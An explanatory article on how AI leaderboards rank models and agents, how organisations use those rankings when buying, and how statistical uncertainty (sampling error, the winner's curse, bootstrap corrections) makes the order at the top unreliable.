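# Choosing AI agents by leaderboard rank: what a rank predicts, where it misleads, and how to test instead

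## What does a leaderboard rank say about an AI agent?

A leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI systems by test scores, people's votes, or a weighted mix of scores. Companies and public bodies consult these lists when choosing a system for a piece of work. First place means something different on each list because the lists are designed differently.

An online shop that wants to automate refunds needs a system that can read a customer's message, find the order, check the refund policy, and then pay, refuse or hand the case to a person. At the system's core is a model, the trained AI system that produces text or actions, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model cannot open the shop's order database on its own. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. The model and scaffold together make an agent,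 which can complete tasks of several steps. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to act on it. The shop delegates refunds when it lets the agent move money without a clerk approving each payment.

### Scores on tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the simplest leaderboards rank models by the share of tasks they get right. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands into a computer terminal, and automated tests determine whether each attempt passes. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, ran every task three times. GPT-6 Astra passed 59.1% of attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 52.0%, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol passed 39.9%.

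The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the software company Zapier, comes closer to the shop's problem. It has 657 workflows in simulated business applications across finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support, and an agent earns partial credit for each objective it completes. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this rule, and the ranking uses that score, but it completed every objective without breaking a guardrail (a limit on what the agent may do) in only 41.6% of workflows. A refund agent that finds the right order and writes a polite reply, but never sends the money, could earn partial credit for a case that the customer would call a failure.

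### Votes

Many of the tasks people give AI have no single right answer to check against. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2025) explains that other leaderboards handle such tasks by having people compare outputs head to head. These leaderboards are called arenas. On the best-known one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count.

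Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor one number, chosen so that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one competitor beats the other. The operators multiply the fitted numbers by 400 and add 1,000, a step that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes as purely cosmetic, to bring them into the range of Elo ratings in chess. On the Elo scale, if model A's rating exceeds model B's by d points, the chance that A wins a vote between them is

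P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win 50% of the votes that pick a winner. A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53%, and one with a 150-point lead wins about 70%. When several models are within 20 points of one another, a buyer can therefore choose one ranked several places lower that voters prefer almost as often. The order can also depend on how the ratings are calculated, University of Michigan Engineering warns. For example, Chatbot Arena previously used the standard Elo system, which has a setting for how much one win or loss changes a rating.

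A vote records which answer a visitor preferred. That is somewhat useful to the shop, since a visitor can judge whether a reply to an angry customer is clear and polite. But an ordinary chat vote involves no payment, so the visitor can't tell whether the agent would have paid the right card. Arena keeps a separate leaderboard for agents, and the shop should at least start from that one instead of the text leaderboard.

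### Composite indexes

A composite index combines the results of several benchmarks into a single weighted score. The weights alone can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A scores 80 on a coding benchmark and 60 on a customer-service benchmark, while model B scores 70 and 72. At equal weights, B leads 71 to 70. With 60% of the weight on coding and 40% on customer service, A leads 72 to 70.8. A overtakes B when coding's weight passes about 55%. Each weighting is defensible for some users, but the shop needs no code written, so it would want B under either one.

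The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a prominent real case. Artificial Analysis (2026) released its version 5 on 27 October. It averages nine benchmarks in four categories of equal weight, with the composition that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out:

| Category (25% each) | Benchmark | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 office tasks within long projects | 15% |
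| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows in business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 jobs in a terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research workflows | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making answers up | 15% |
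| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

A model's index score depends on how results are scaled as well as how they are weighted. AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, which has to be converted to a fraction before it can enter an average. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the conversion subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. When version 5 appeared, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1812, which converts to 0.656 and contributes 9.8 points to its index score. A lead of 100 Elo points, which by the arena formula means winning 64% of comparisons, adds only 0.75 of an index point. A different divisor would change how much the same lead adds.

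The index's mix of tests also changes often. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 14% of the index to τ³-Banking, a customer-service test and the component nearest to refunds. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had no room left to improve. By then τ³-Banking's weight was 5%. Version 4.3, which followed on 7 September, replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA at the same 5%, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0. Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons for these changes. It wanted tasks closer to real work, and more private test material so that developers could not tune their models to it. But a shop that had followed the index since June for its customer-service content would have been following a different mix of tests by the autumn.

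These revisions changed the order of the models. Under version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first in August with a score of 63. GPT-6 Astra entered on the same version in early September with 61, which Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed level with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* listed it eighth among 202 entries. Four days later, under version 4.3, Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place at 53, two points above Opus 5 and six above GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores fell because the tests were harder. Artificial Analysis also revised some of its grading in version 4.2, so the new components and weights may not explain the whole shift.

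Rankings also shifted with version 5 of the index. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5.5 entered in second place on 28 September with 56 points, two behind Opus 5.5. A month later, version 5 had Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 55, with Sonnet 5.5 outside the top three. By 17 November, new releases had overtaken Opus 5.5 too, putting it behind Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

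Version 4.1.1, however, mainly upgraded the models that do the grading and left the order largely unchanged. The reshuffles in other revisions were among strong models, and Fable 5.1 led or shared the lead through both September revisions. The index separates strong models from weak ones far more consistently than it ranks the strong ones.

Different composite indexes can rank the same models differently. Artificial Analysis found a tie between Astra and Fable 5.1, but Astra led 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite published by the research group Epoch AI, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Epoch's order reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164.

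### How closely two orders agree

Comparisons like these call for a single number, and the usual one is a rank correlation. It runs from 1, when two lists put everything in the same order, through 0, when they have nothing to do with each other, to −1, when one list is the other upside down. The common version, Spearman's rho, works from the gap g between each model's positions on the two lists. For n models without ties,

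rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of g²) / (n(n² − 1))

Six of the models that Artificial Analysis tested for version 5 show how to read a rank correlation (rho). The full index ranks them, from first to last, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Terminal-Bench-Science gives the same order except that Astra beats Opus 5.5. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, so rho is 0.94 for all six models, but it is only 0.5 for the top three. Some of the agreement is automatic, because Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the index. Even with a correlation of 0.94, a buyer who used the index to choose the best agent for scientific workflows would have picked Opus 5.5 instead of Astra. Buyers mostly choose among the top few models, where a high correlation for the whole field is least informative.

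### From a rank to a purchase

A rank omits theagents' prices and the gaps between their scores. In version 5, third-placed GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points below Opus 5.5 but cost $1.27 per index task, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5. A shop with thousands of small refunds to process would probably care more about the difference in price than the difference in score.

But if the shop simply picks the top-ranked model, it relies on four separate inferences, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

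1. The order is real. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. The shop assumes that fresh tasks of the same kind would produce the same order, although six of the nine benchmarks have fewer than 150 tasks and a one-point gap may be no more than sampling error.

2. The order carries over to my task. The technical name for this is predictive validity: how well order or score on a test predicts order or score where the agent will be used. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* takes a moderate position, that intelligence generally translates across uses but that particular tests may be more relevant to some of them. The shop's case shows why the qualification matters. When version 5 appeared, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench-AA, the component nearest to refunds, with 78%. On the index as a whole it scored 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

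3. The rank describes the product I will run. Artificial Analysis lists a model separately at each effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons before it acts. Opus 5.5 earned its 58 at maximum effort. At low effort it scored 35, one point below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, at maximum effort. Low effort costs about a tenth as much per task, so it is the setting that a shop with many simple cases would be tempted to buy. The shop will also put the model in its own scaffold, which can change the results again.

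4. The rank covers the failures I care about. On AutomationBench-AA an agent that breaks a guardrail gets zero for the task, and so does an agent that completes none of it. To the shop these are very different events. In one case a customer waits a day for a person to step in; in the other the agent may have sent the money to a stranger. Two agents with the same score could differ greatly in how often they do the second thing, and the shop could not see it from their places on the list.

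## Do organisations choose models and agents by rank?

Few organisations appear to buy whatever ranks first on a leaderboard. Surveys and interviews suggest that some use rankings to decide which models to try, then choose based on trials, price, colleagues' advice or existing relationships with suppliers. The studies so far don't clearly show how many do this. Rankings still matter as a first filter, because the models they exclude are never tried. If the shop tested only the top five models on the Artificial Analysis index, it would miss Gemini 4 Argon, which leads the benchmark most similar to handling refunds.

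### What buyers report

The most direct evidence from buyers comes from *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It draws on a survey of 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and conversations with more than two dozen corporate buyers. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that companies increasingly use external benchmarks such as LM Arena (now Arena) as an initial filter. They compare this to using the Magic Quadrant, the research firm Gartner's chart of competing software suppliers, which many companies consult before they buy.

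After the filter, the buyers still relied on internal benchmarks, sets of their own cases with known right answers, and feedback from developers. One said that companies look at the external benchmarks but "you still need to assess yourself". Wang and colleagues do not state in their text how many of the 100 consult rankings, so the survey supports little more than the claim that some large companies do.

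Andreessen Horowitz also had a financial interest in Arena, the leaderboard it named. Thirteen days before the survey appeared, *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) announced that the firm was a founding investor in the company that runs Arena. Midha hoped that "Arena-tested" would become a seal of approval for AI. The survey answers date from 8 May, before that announcement, and the buyer quoted on rankings was lukewarm about them. The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the emphasis on Arena than to doubt that buyers look at rankings at all.

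Once companies have a shortlist, other criteria seem to matter more. According to Wang and colleagues, security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability since the previous year's survey, and one executive explained that every model was now good enough for most tasks. Companies wanted a leading model with a strong brand for their most visible or demanding applications. For simple internal tasks, they often chose on cost alone.

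Rankings play an even smaller part in the firm's next survey. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports on 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Of these, 65% preferred to buy from incumbent suppliers when they could, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement, none of which any leaderboard measures. The figure is for finished applications such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, not models. A company that buys this way largely leaves the choice of model to its supplier, which may or may not follow rankings.

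The same survey gives mixed evidence on whether companies choose the most advanced models. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time, and executives said they adopted them for software development and data analysis because of gains in capability. But many OpenAI customers had stayed on older models that still worked well enough. The executives came from a vendor's database, not a random sample, and their companies may be further ahead with AI than most. Andreessen Horowitz discloses that it invests in OpenAI.

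### How teams that build agents choose

Executives may not know how their engineers picked a model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) questioned engineers directly. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots serving real users. They also surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a deployed system.

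In the 20 interviews, 17 teams said they used closed models, and 10 named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were then frontier models. Engineers tried the most powerful models they could access and kept the one that worked best in their own application. These teams considered the running cost negligible compared with the salaries of the experts whose time the agent saved, so they had little reason to start with a cheaper model.

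So the final choice rested on trials, but somebody first had to decide which models counted as the most powerful. A leaderboard could easily have shaped that shortlist, though the paper's main text does not record whether one did. Developers' announcements or colleagues' opinions could have led to a similar list.

The trials were often informal. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set of their own (a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs). They used A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a system, as well as user feedback and monitoring of the live agent. The other five built their own sets, one from scratch with answers from experts and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

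The teams in the 75% had evidence from their own users, though not from a fixed test, so the figure is not the share of teams that trusted public rankings. An A/B test needs both candidates running, so working through a long list this way takes a lot of work. A team without a test set will probably try fewer models, which makes the way it chose its shortlist more important.

The sample is small and selective. Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network and widened the search from there, and most of the teams were in the Americas. All of them had at least piloted an agent, so a company that bought the top-ranked model, failed with it and gave up would not appear. Even if the 20 teams were a random sample, 15 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share between about 53% and 89%.

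Teams also have reasons to ignore a change at the top of a ranking. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept an old model running beside its replacement because they had built their prompts, scaffold and tests around the old model's behaviour, and the new one could break them. Wang and colleagues heard the same from buyers in 2025. Most companies had treated models as interchangeable a year earlier, but switching had become a large engineering job because agents now had many steps and pages of tuned instructions.

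### Distrust and use together

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. The six graduate students and two postdocs were recruited through the University of Waterloo, and none was buying for an organisation. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers when picking a model, and one of them put this at 90% of usage. Seven also knew that companies can tune a model to a fixed benchmark.

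The paper's main claim is that all eight participants distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Its coding of the interviews supports a weaker claim, since it marks six participants as pragmatic sceptics and only three as using leaderboards to filter candidates. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The interviewer showed participants examples of leaderboards, so some of the scepticism may have formed during the conversation. The interviews do establish that a person can distrust rankings and still use them. One participant described a ranking as a kind of prior that limited the search.

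People who rely on peers to choose a model may still be influenced by rank indirectly. A labmate who recommends a model may have found it on a leaderboard, and the person who takes the advice may not know that. If so, interviewing that person won't reveal the leaderboard's influence.

### What usage records add

Usage records don't depend on what people remember or admit. The best public source is OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models. It publishes how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) each model processes.

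Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched OpenRouter's traffic from January 2025 to September 2026 with ratings on Arena. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader carried 70% of the tokens. This is consistent with developers following the ranking but doesn't establish it. The band is wide enough that a model at its lower edge would still win about three in ten decided votes against the leader. The 70% also needs to be compared with the share of available models inside the band. If most were inside it, most usage would fall there even if developers chose at random, and the band has filled up as the gaps between models have narrowed.

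Over the same period, usage spread out. Raman and colleagues measured this with the effective number of models, which is

effective number = 1 / (sum of s²)

where s is each model's share of tokens. Two models with half the traffic each give an effective number of 2. If one has 80% and the other 20%, the number is only 1.47, because the second model hardly counts. Between January 2025 and August 2026 the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold, and the effective number of developers 2.7-fold. If everyone used whichever model stood first on a single list, the number would stay close to 1. The spread still fits a looser kind of following, in which each developer picks from a crowded group near the top or consults a different list for each task.

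The match between the two sources covers 71.3% of OpenRouter's tokens. OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are mostly app developers who can change models by editing one line of code, and few are large companies with negotiated contracts.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap by adding records from Microsoft Azure, where more established firms buy. It measures intelligence by the Artificial Analysis index and finds that demand was not concentrated on the top models in either set of records. Programmers used models close to the frontier. For role-play and translation, people mostly used considerably lower-scoring models, presumably because a better one was not worth the extra money.

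Their firm-level data also cast some doubt on the surveys' finding that companies use many models. In any given month, more than half of the firms used a single model, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their traffic to one. Azure hosts only part of the market, so a firm that relied on one model there may have used others elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' count included models that companies were only testing. But if most of a firm's work goes to one model, the choice of that model matters more than a long list of approved suppliers would suggest.

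Developers also sometimes favour a model with lower scores. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. Gemini scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, against 60.4% for Claude without its extended reasoning, and cost $1.25 per million tokens against Claude's $3. Claude still drew more traffic on OpenRouter. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, or that brand and integration with coding tools kept people loyal. However, Gemini had been out for less than three weeks when the data ended, and Google limited how much developers could use the free version.

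### Does a high rank cause use?

None of the evidence so far shows that a high rank brings a model more users. If a model is better than its rivals at most things, Arena's visitors will vote for it, and developers who have never opened Arena will choose it after their own trials. Its rating and usage would rise together even if Arena kept its ratings secret. For this kind of reason, Raman and colleagues make no causal claim.

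To separate the two, a researcher would need a model whose displayed rank changed while the model itself stayed the same. The September revisions of the Artificial Analysis index lifted GPT-6 Astra into a tie for first this way, but Astra was brand new, and new models gain users in their first weeks anyway. Older models that the revisions reordered would be a better test. There doesn't seem to be a published study of this kind.

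The nearest thing to causal evidence comes from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They estimated how usage on OpenRouter depends on capability, with weekly data on 261 model versions from February 2024 to May 2026. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(s / s₀) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other features

Here, s is a version's share of tokens, and s₀ is the share going to free versions and to models outside the sample. The other features include speed, the amount of text a model can take in, the developer's general popularity and the week. The authors estimated capability, in standard deviations, by fitting a statistical model to many benchmark results.

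They estimate θ at 2.74, so at the same price, one standard deviation more capability goes with about 15 times the share. Most real choices involve much smaller gaps, and a tenth of a standard deviation goes with about 1.3 times the share. The estimate hardly moved when they let each developer's popularity vary from quarter to quarter, so brand alone is unlikely to explain the relationship. It also stayed within 11% when they measured capability with Epoch AI's index instead.

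The relation also differs by use, with an estimate of 3.0 for programming and only 0.5 for trivia, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is some evidence against blind deference to rankings, since developers who copied one overall list for every purpose should show about the same sensitivity in every use. Developers seem to pay for capability where it makes a difference to them.

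But capability as Zhang and colleagues measure it is not the rank a buyer sees on a leaderboard. Developers may have read the scores, or they may have tried the models and noticed the difference. Zhang and colleagues also looked at what happens when a strong rival appears, but could not isolate the effect, because strong models arrive so often that there is almost no quiet period to compare with. A model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival's release, and by about 21% in the rare four-week windows without one. A study of rank changes would have the same problem.

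A model's popularity gives a buyer some evidence of quality beyond its scores if developers try models for themselves, but adds very little to the rankings if developers mostly copy them. It is not yet known which they do.

### When software makes the choice

Increasingly, software called a router, rather than a person, picks which of several models handles each query. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) describes the usual design as a choice between a cheaper model and a stronger one. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed routes simple subtasks to small models and complex reasoning to powerful ones.

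Someone has to specify which model is stronger, or give the router data to work that out. Arena votes and benchmark scores are obvious candidates. If a router used a general ranking, one decision by its designer would determine thousands of later choices that nobody reviews. The shop's most complicated refunds would go to the highest-ranked model regardless of how well it handled refunds. A router built on results from the shop's own cases would avoid this problem, and could well choose better than a manager using a leaderboard.

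It is unclear how many routers rely on public rankings. This also affects how to interpret the usage data, because Raman and colleagues' records include traffic for which OpenRouter chose the model automatically. Some of the match between rating and use may therefore reflect a software rule rather than a developer's judgement.

### Why people lean on rankings they distrust

Organisations use leaderboards partly because there are far too many models to try. Demirer and colleagues counted 651 on OpenRouter by December 2025. A buyer can reasonably use a leaderboard they only partly trust to make a shortlist, provided they then test the models on it. They are deferring to the rank if they never test, or if they choose a highly ranked model despite poor results in their own trial.

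The best-evidenced reason why that might happen is the time and effort that testing takes. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues studied needed months to collect and label cases because their fields had no public data. A team that builds voice agents had different tools and local dialogue for every client, so no single test set would work for all of them. For agents that handle insurance approvals, feedback comes late, as financial losses or delays for patients. Zhang and colleagues add that a heavy user of AI recovers the cost of checking and integrating a new model within weeks, while a light user may never do so. They offer this to explain how quickly developers switch models, but did not measure it directly.

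These studies don't show that the expense of testing led teams to choose by rank. The teams without test sets mostly turned to their users and to experts. Small organisations that have neither may behave differently, but none of these studies looked at them specifically.

Buyers may also follow ranks because they cannot interpret scores, but the evidence for this is thin. A shopkeeper may have no idea whether 72% on a benchmark is good, but will understand "second place". One of the eight Waterloo participants could not say what a score of 68% or 72% meant on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for models, and another did not know what the columns of a leaderboard stood for. However, Sadeghi and colleagues found that people in this position asked coworkers or went with a familiar brand, so the interviews do not connect the difficulty to following ranks.

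The last explanation is that a top-ranked choice is easy to defend. If the refund agent pays the wrong people, the manager who bought it can point out that it was first on a well-known list. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. The comparison with Gartner's charts and the preference for strong brands in highly visible applications offer some indirect support, although a buyer who simply wanted quality would act the same way. Choosing an established supplier is similarly easy to defend, and 65% of the executives in the 2026 survey preferred one. A fairly simple experiment could test the idea by giving managers the same trial results and ranking, telling half of them that they will have to justify their choice to a superior, and checking whether that half picks the top-ranked model more often.

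## How certain is the order at the top of a leaderboard?

On most leaderboards that researchers have checked, the top few entries score so close together that a different sample of tasks or voters could reorder them. A manager who justifies a purchase by pointing to first place is therefore relying on a result that fresh tasks often wouldn't reproduce. The difference between strong and weak entries is much more certain. But even a real lead can disappear within weeks, because developers often release new models.

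### Sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the many similar tasks that its designers could have picked. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems in open-source software that an agent has to fix. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed a copy of its leaderboard from February 2026, when two agents shared first place with 79.2%. With 500 other problems, both scores would have come out a little differently. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For an agent that solves a share p of N tasks,

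standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For the leaders' score of p = 0.792 on N = 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the agent's true ability, meaning the share of tasks it would solve given an unlimited supply of similar ones. The leaders' true ability could therefore be from about 76% to 83%. The agents tied for fifth place scored 76.8%, which is inside that range.

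Scores on smaller benchmarks are less precise. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, 7 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The standard error of Astra's score is between 3.5 and 6 points, depending on how much its results varied across the three runs at each task.

### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, checking whether their ranges overlap makes the order look less certain than it is. If a benchmark happens to include many unusually hard problems, both scores fall and the gap between them hardly changes. It is better to compare the results task by task and look at where the agents differ. If only agent A solved u of the tasks and only agent B solved v of them, A leads by (u − v)/N, and

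standard error of the lead = √(u + v − (u − v)²/N) / N

Suppose agent A solves 396 of 500 tasks (79.2%) and agent B solves 384 (76.8%), a lead of 2.4 points. If their results were unrelated, the lead would have a standard error of 2.6 points and could easily be luck. But if they disagree on only 40 tasks, 26 that only A solved and 14 that only B solved, the standard error is 1.3 points. The lead is then nearly two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that A is better.

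Tasks on which every agent gets the same result don't help to rank the agents. SWE-bench Verified had 28 of them in the February copy. Readers can compare agents task by task only if the leaderboard publishes each agent's result on each task, as SWE-bench does. Buyers who run candidates on their own tasks will have the same kind of data.

### The winner's curse

The highest score on a leaderboard tends to overstate the ability of the agent that earned it. Every score includes some luck, and an agent with good luck is more likely to finish first. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated how much oil was there.

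The effect grows with the number of close competitors. If ten equally good agents have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of their scores will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors too high. The figure is 0.56 for two agents and 2.5 for a hundred. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the top score among ten will be about 2.8 points too high on average.

In practice agents attempt the same tasks, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. If the correlation between every pair of agents is ρ, the winner's expected excess is

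1.54 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

Luck shared by all ten agents moves their scores together, so it doesn't affect which one wins. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 2.8 points to 2.0.

The winner's curse almost disappears when one competitor is clearly better. Xu and colleagues simulated two models on 500 tasks. When the models' true abilities were 50% and 50.5%, the winning score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true abilities were 50% and 60%, the winning score was less than 0.01 points too high on average.

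This partly supports choosing by rank, because the order is least reliable where a wrong choice matters least, at least for work like the benchmark's. A buyer who picked the worse of the two close models would lose only half a point. The uncertainty matters more when the buyer pays a lot more for a small lead, such as Claude Opus 5.5's three points over the far cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

The winner's curse affects private benchmarks too, because it comes from sorting noisy scores, not from cheating. A developer who tests many private variants and publishes only the best one gets a further boost from the same effect.

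### Correcting a leaderboard for luck

Xu and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much luck helped the leaders and how far it could have changed the order. On SWE-bench Verified, where they had results for 173 agents, it works like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats. (268 is 500 to the power 0.9.) Each task brings all 173 agents' results with it, so the agents still face the same tasks.
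2. Rank the agents again on the drawn tasks.
3. For each place, note how much higher the agent now in that place scored on the drawn tasks than on all 500. For first place this is usually a positive number, because the draw happened to suit the agent that won it.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess for each place. Multiply it by √(268/500), because scores on fewer tasks contain more luck, and subtract the result from the published score in that place.
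5. Count how often each agent landed in each place. The middle 80% of these results give the agent's rank interval.
6. Go down the leaderboard from the top, adding agents to a tier as long as all their intervals have at least one place in common. When the next agent's interval doesn't fit, start a new tier.

The standard bootstrap draws 500 tasks each time, but it treats the published gaps between close agents as real, when they are partly luck. Smaller draws are noisier, so close agents swap places more often. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated leaderboards that imitated SWE-bench Verified, where the agents' true abilities were known. Before correction, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The standard bootstrap reduced this error to 0.46 points, and the smaller draws reduced it to 0.21.

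On the real leaderboard, the method lowers both leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The correction is small, but the order is still uncertain. Each leader came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the third-place agent came first in 26%. Both leaders' rank intervals run from 1 to 6, and the top tier contains 13 agents. The two leaders also use the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, in different scaffolds, so settling their order wouldn't help anyone choose a model.

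In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. The median gain was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The seven agents with the smaller gains may still have been better than the ones they overtook. Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation for the leaders of February 2026, not for each record at the time, and the inflation of one score is different from the uncertainty in the gap between two.

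The figure of 13 agents in the top tier depends heavily on the method of analysis. With intervals that cover 95% of the results instead of 80%, the tier grows to 24. Problems from the same software project tend to resemble one another, and when Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the tier shrank to 4. In that version, the third-placed agent came first more often than either leader. This check is rough because the 500 problems come from only 12 projects. The estimated inflation of the winning score barely changed, so it is a firmer result than the size of the tier.

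Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks in all. The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on half of them. On 12 of the 14, the top tier had more than one member. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
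| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
| τ²-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| τ²-bench Retail | Customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | Customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| LiveBench | Following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| WildBench | Chat requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

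The shop that wants to automate refunds would look first at τ²-bench Retail. Five of its seven entries are in the top tier, so the test gives the shop little reason to prefer first place to fifth. Telecom has a clear leader, which came first in 94% of the draws, but that share fell to 76% when Xu and colleagues allowed for similarities between tasks about the same kind of issue.

Adding tasks makes the order more certain, but slowly. Halving the expected inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the inflation down to half a point.

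They also checked for the winner's curse more directly by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranking the entries on one half, and scoring the winner on the other. Over 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the winner scored an average of 2.38 points higher on the half used to rank it than on the other half. After the correction, the average error was 0.73 points. Luck affects scores more on half a benchmark than on a whole one, so these figures are larger than they would be for the full leaderboards.

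The correction was less dependable on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. It left 3.2 points of a 7.8-point error on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, and it took off 1.6 points too many on τ²-bench Airline. Xu and colleagues also used results the leaderboards had already published, so their intervals don't include the variation from running the same agent again, and the order at the top is probably even less certain than they estimate.

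### How many votes decide an arena

Arena ratings have sampling error too, because they depend on which visitors vote and what they ask. If one model has a true lead of 20 points over another, its expected share of the votes is two standard errors above an even split after about 1,200 decided votes between them. A 5-point lead takes about 19,000. Arena can use fewer direct votes because it also counts each model's results against all the other models.

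Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the winner. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower, which lowers a rating more than losing to a close rival does.

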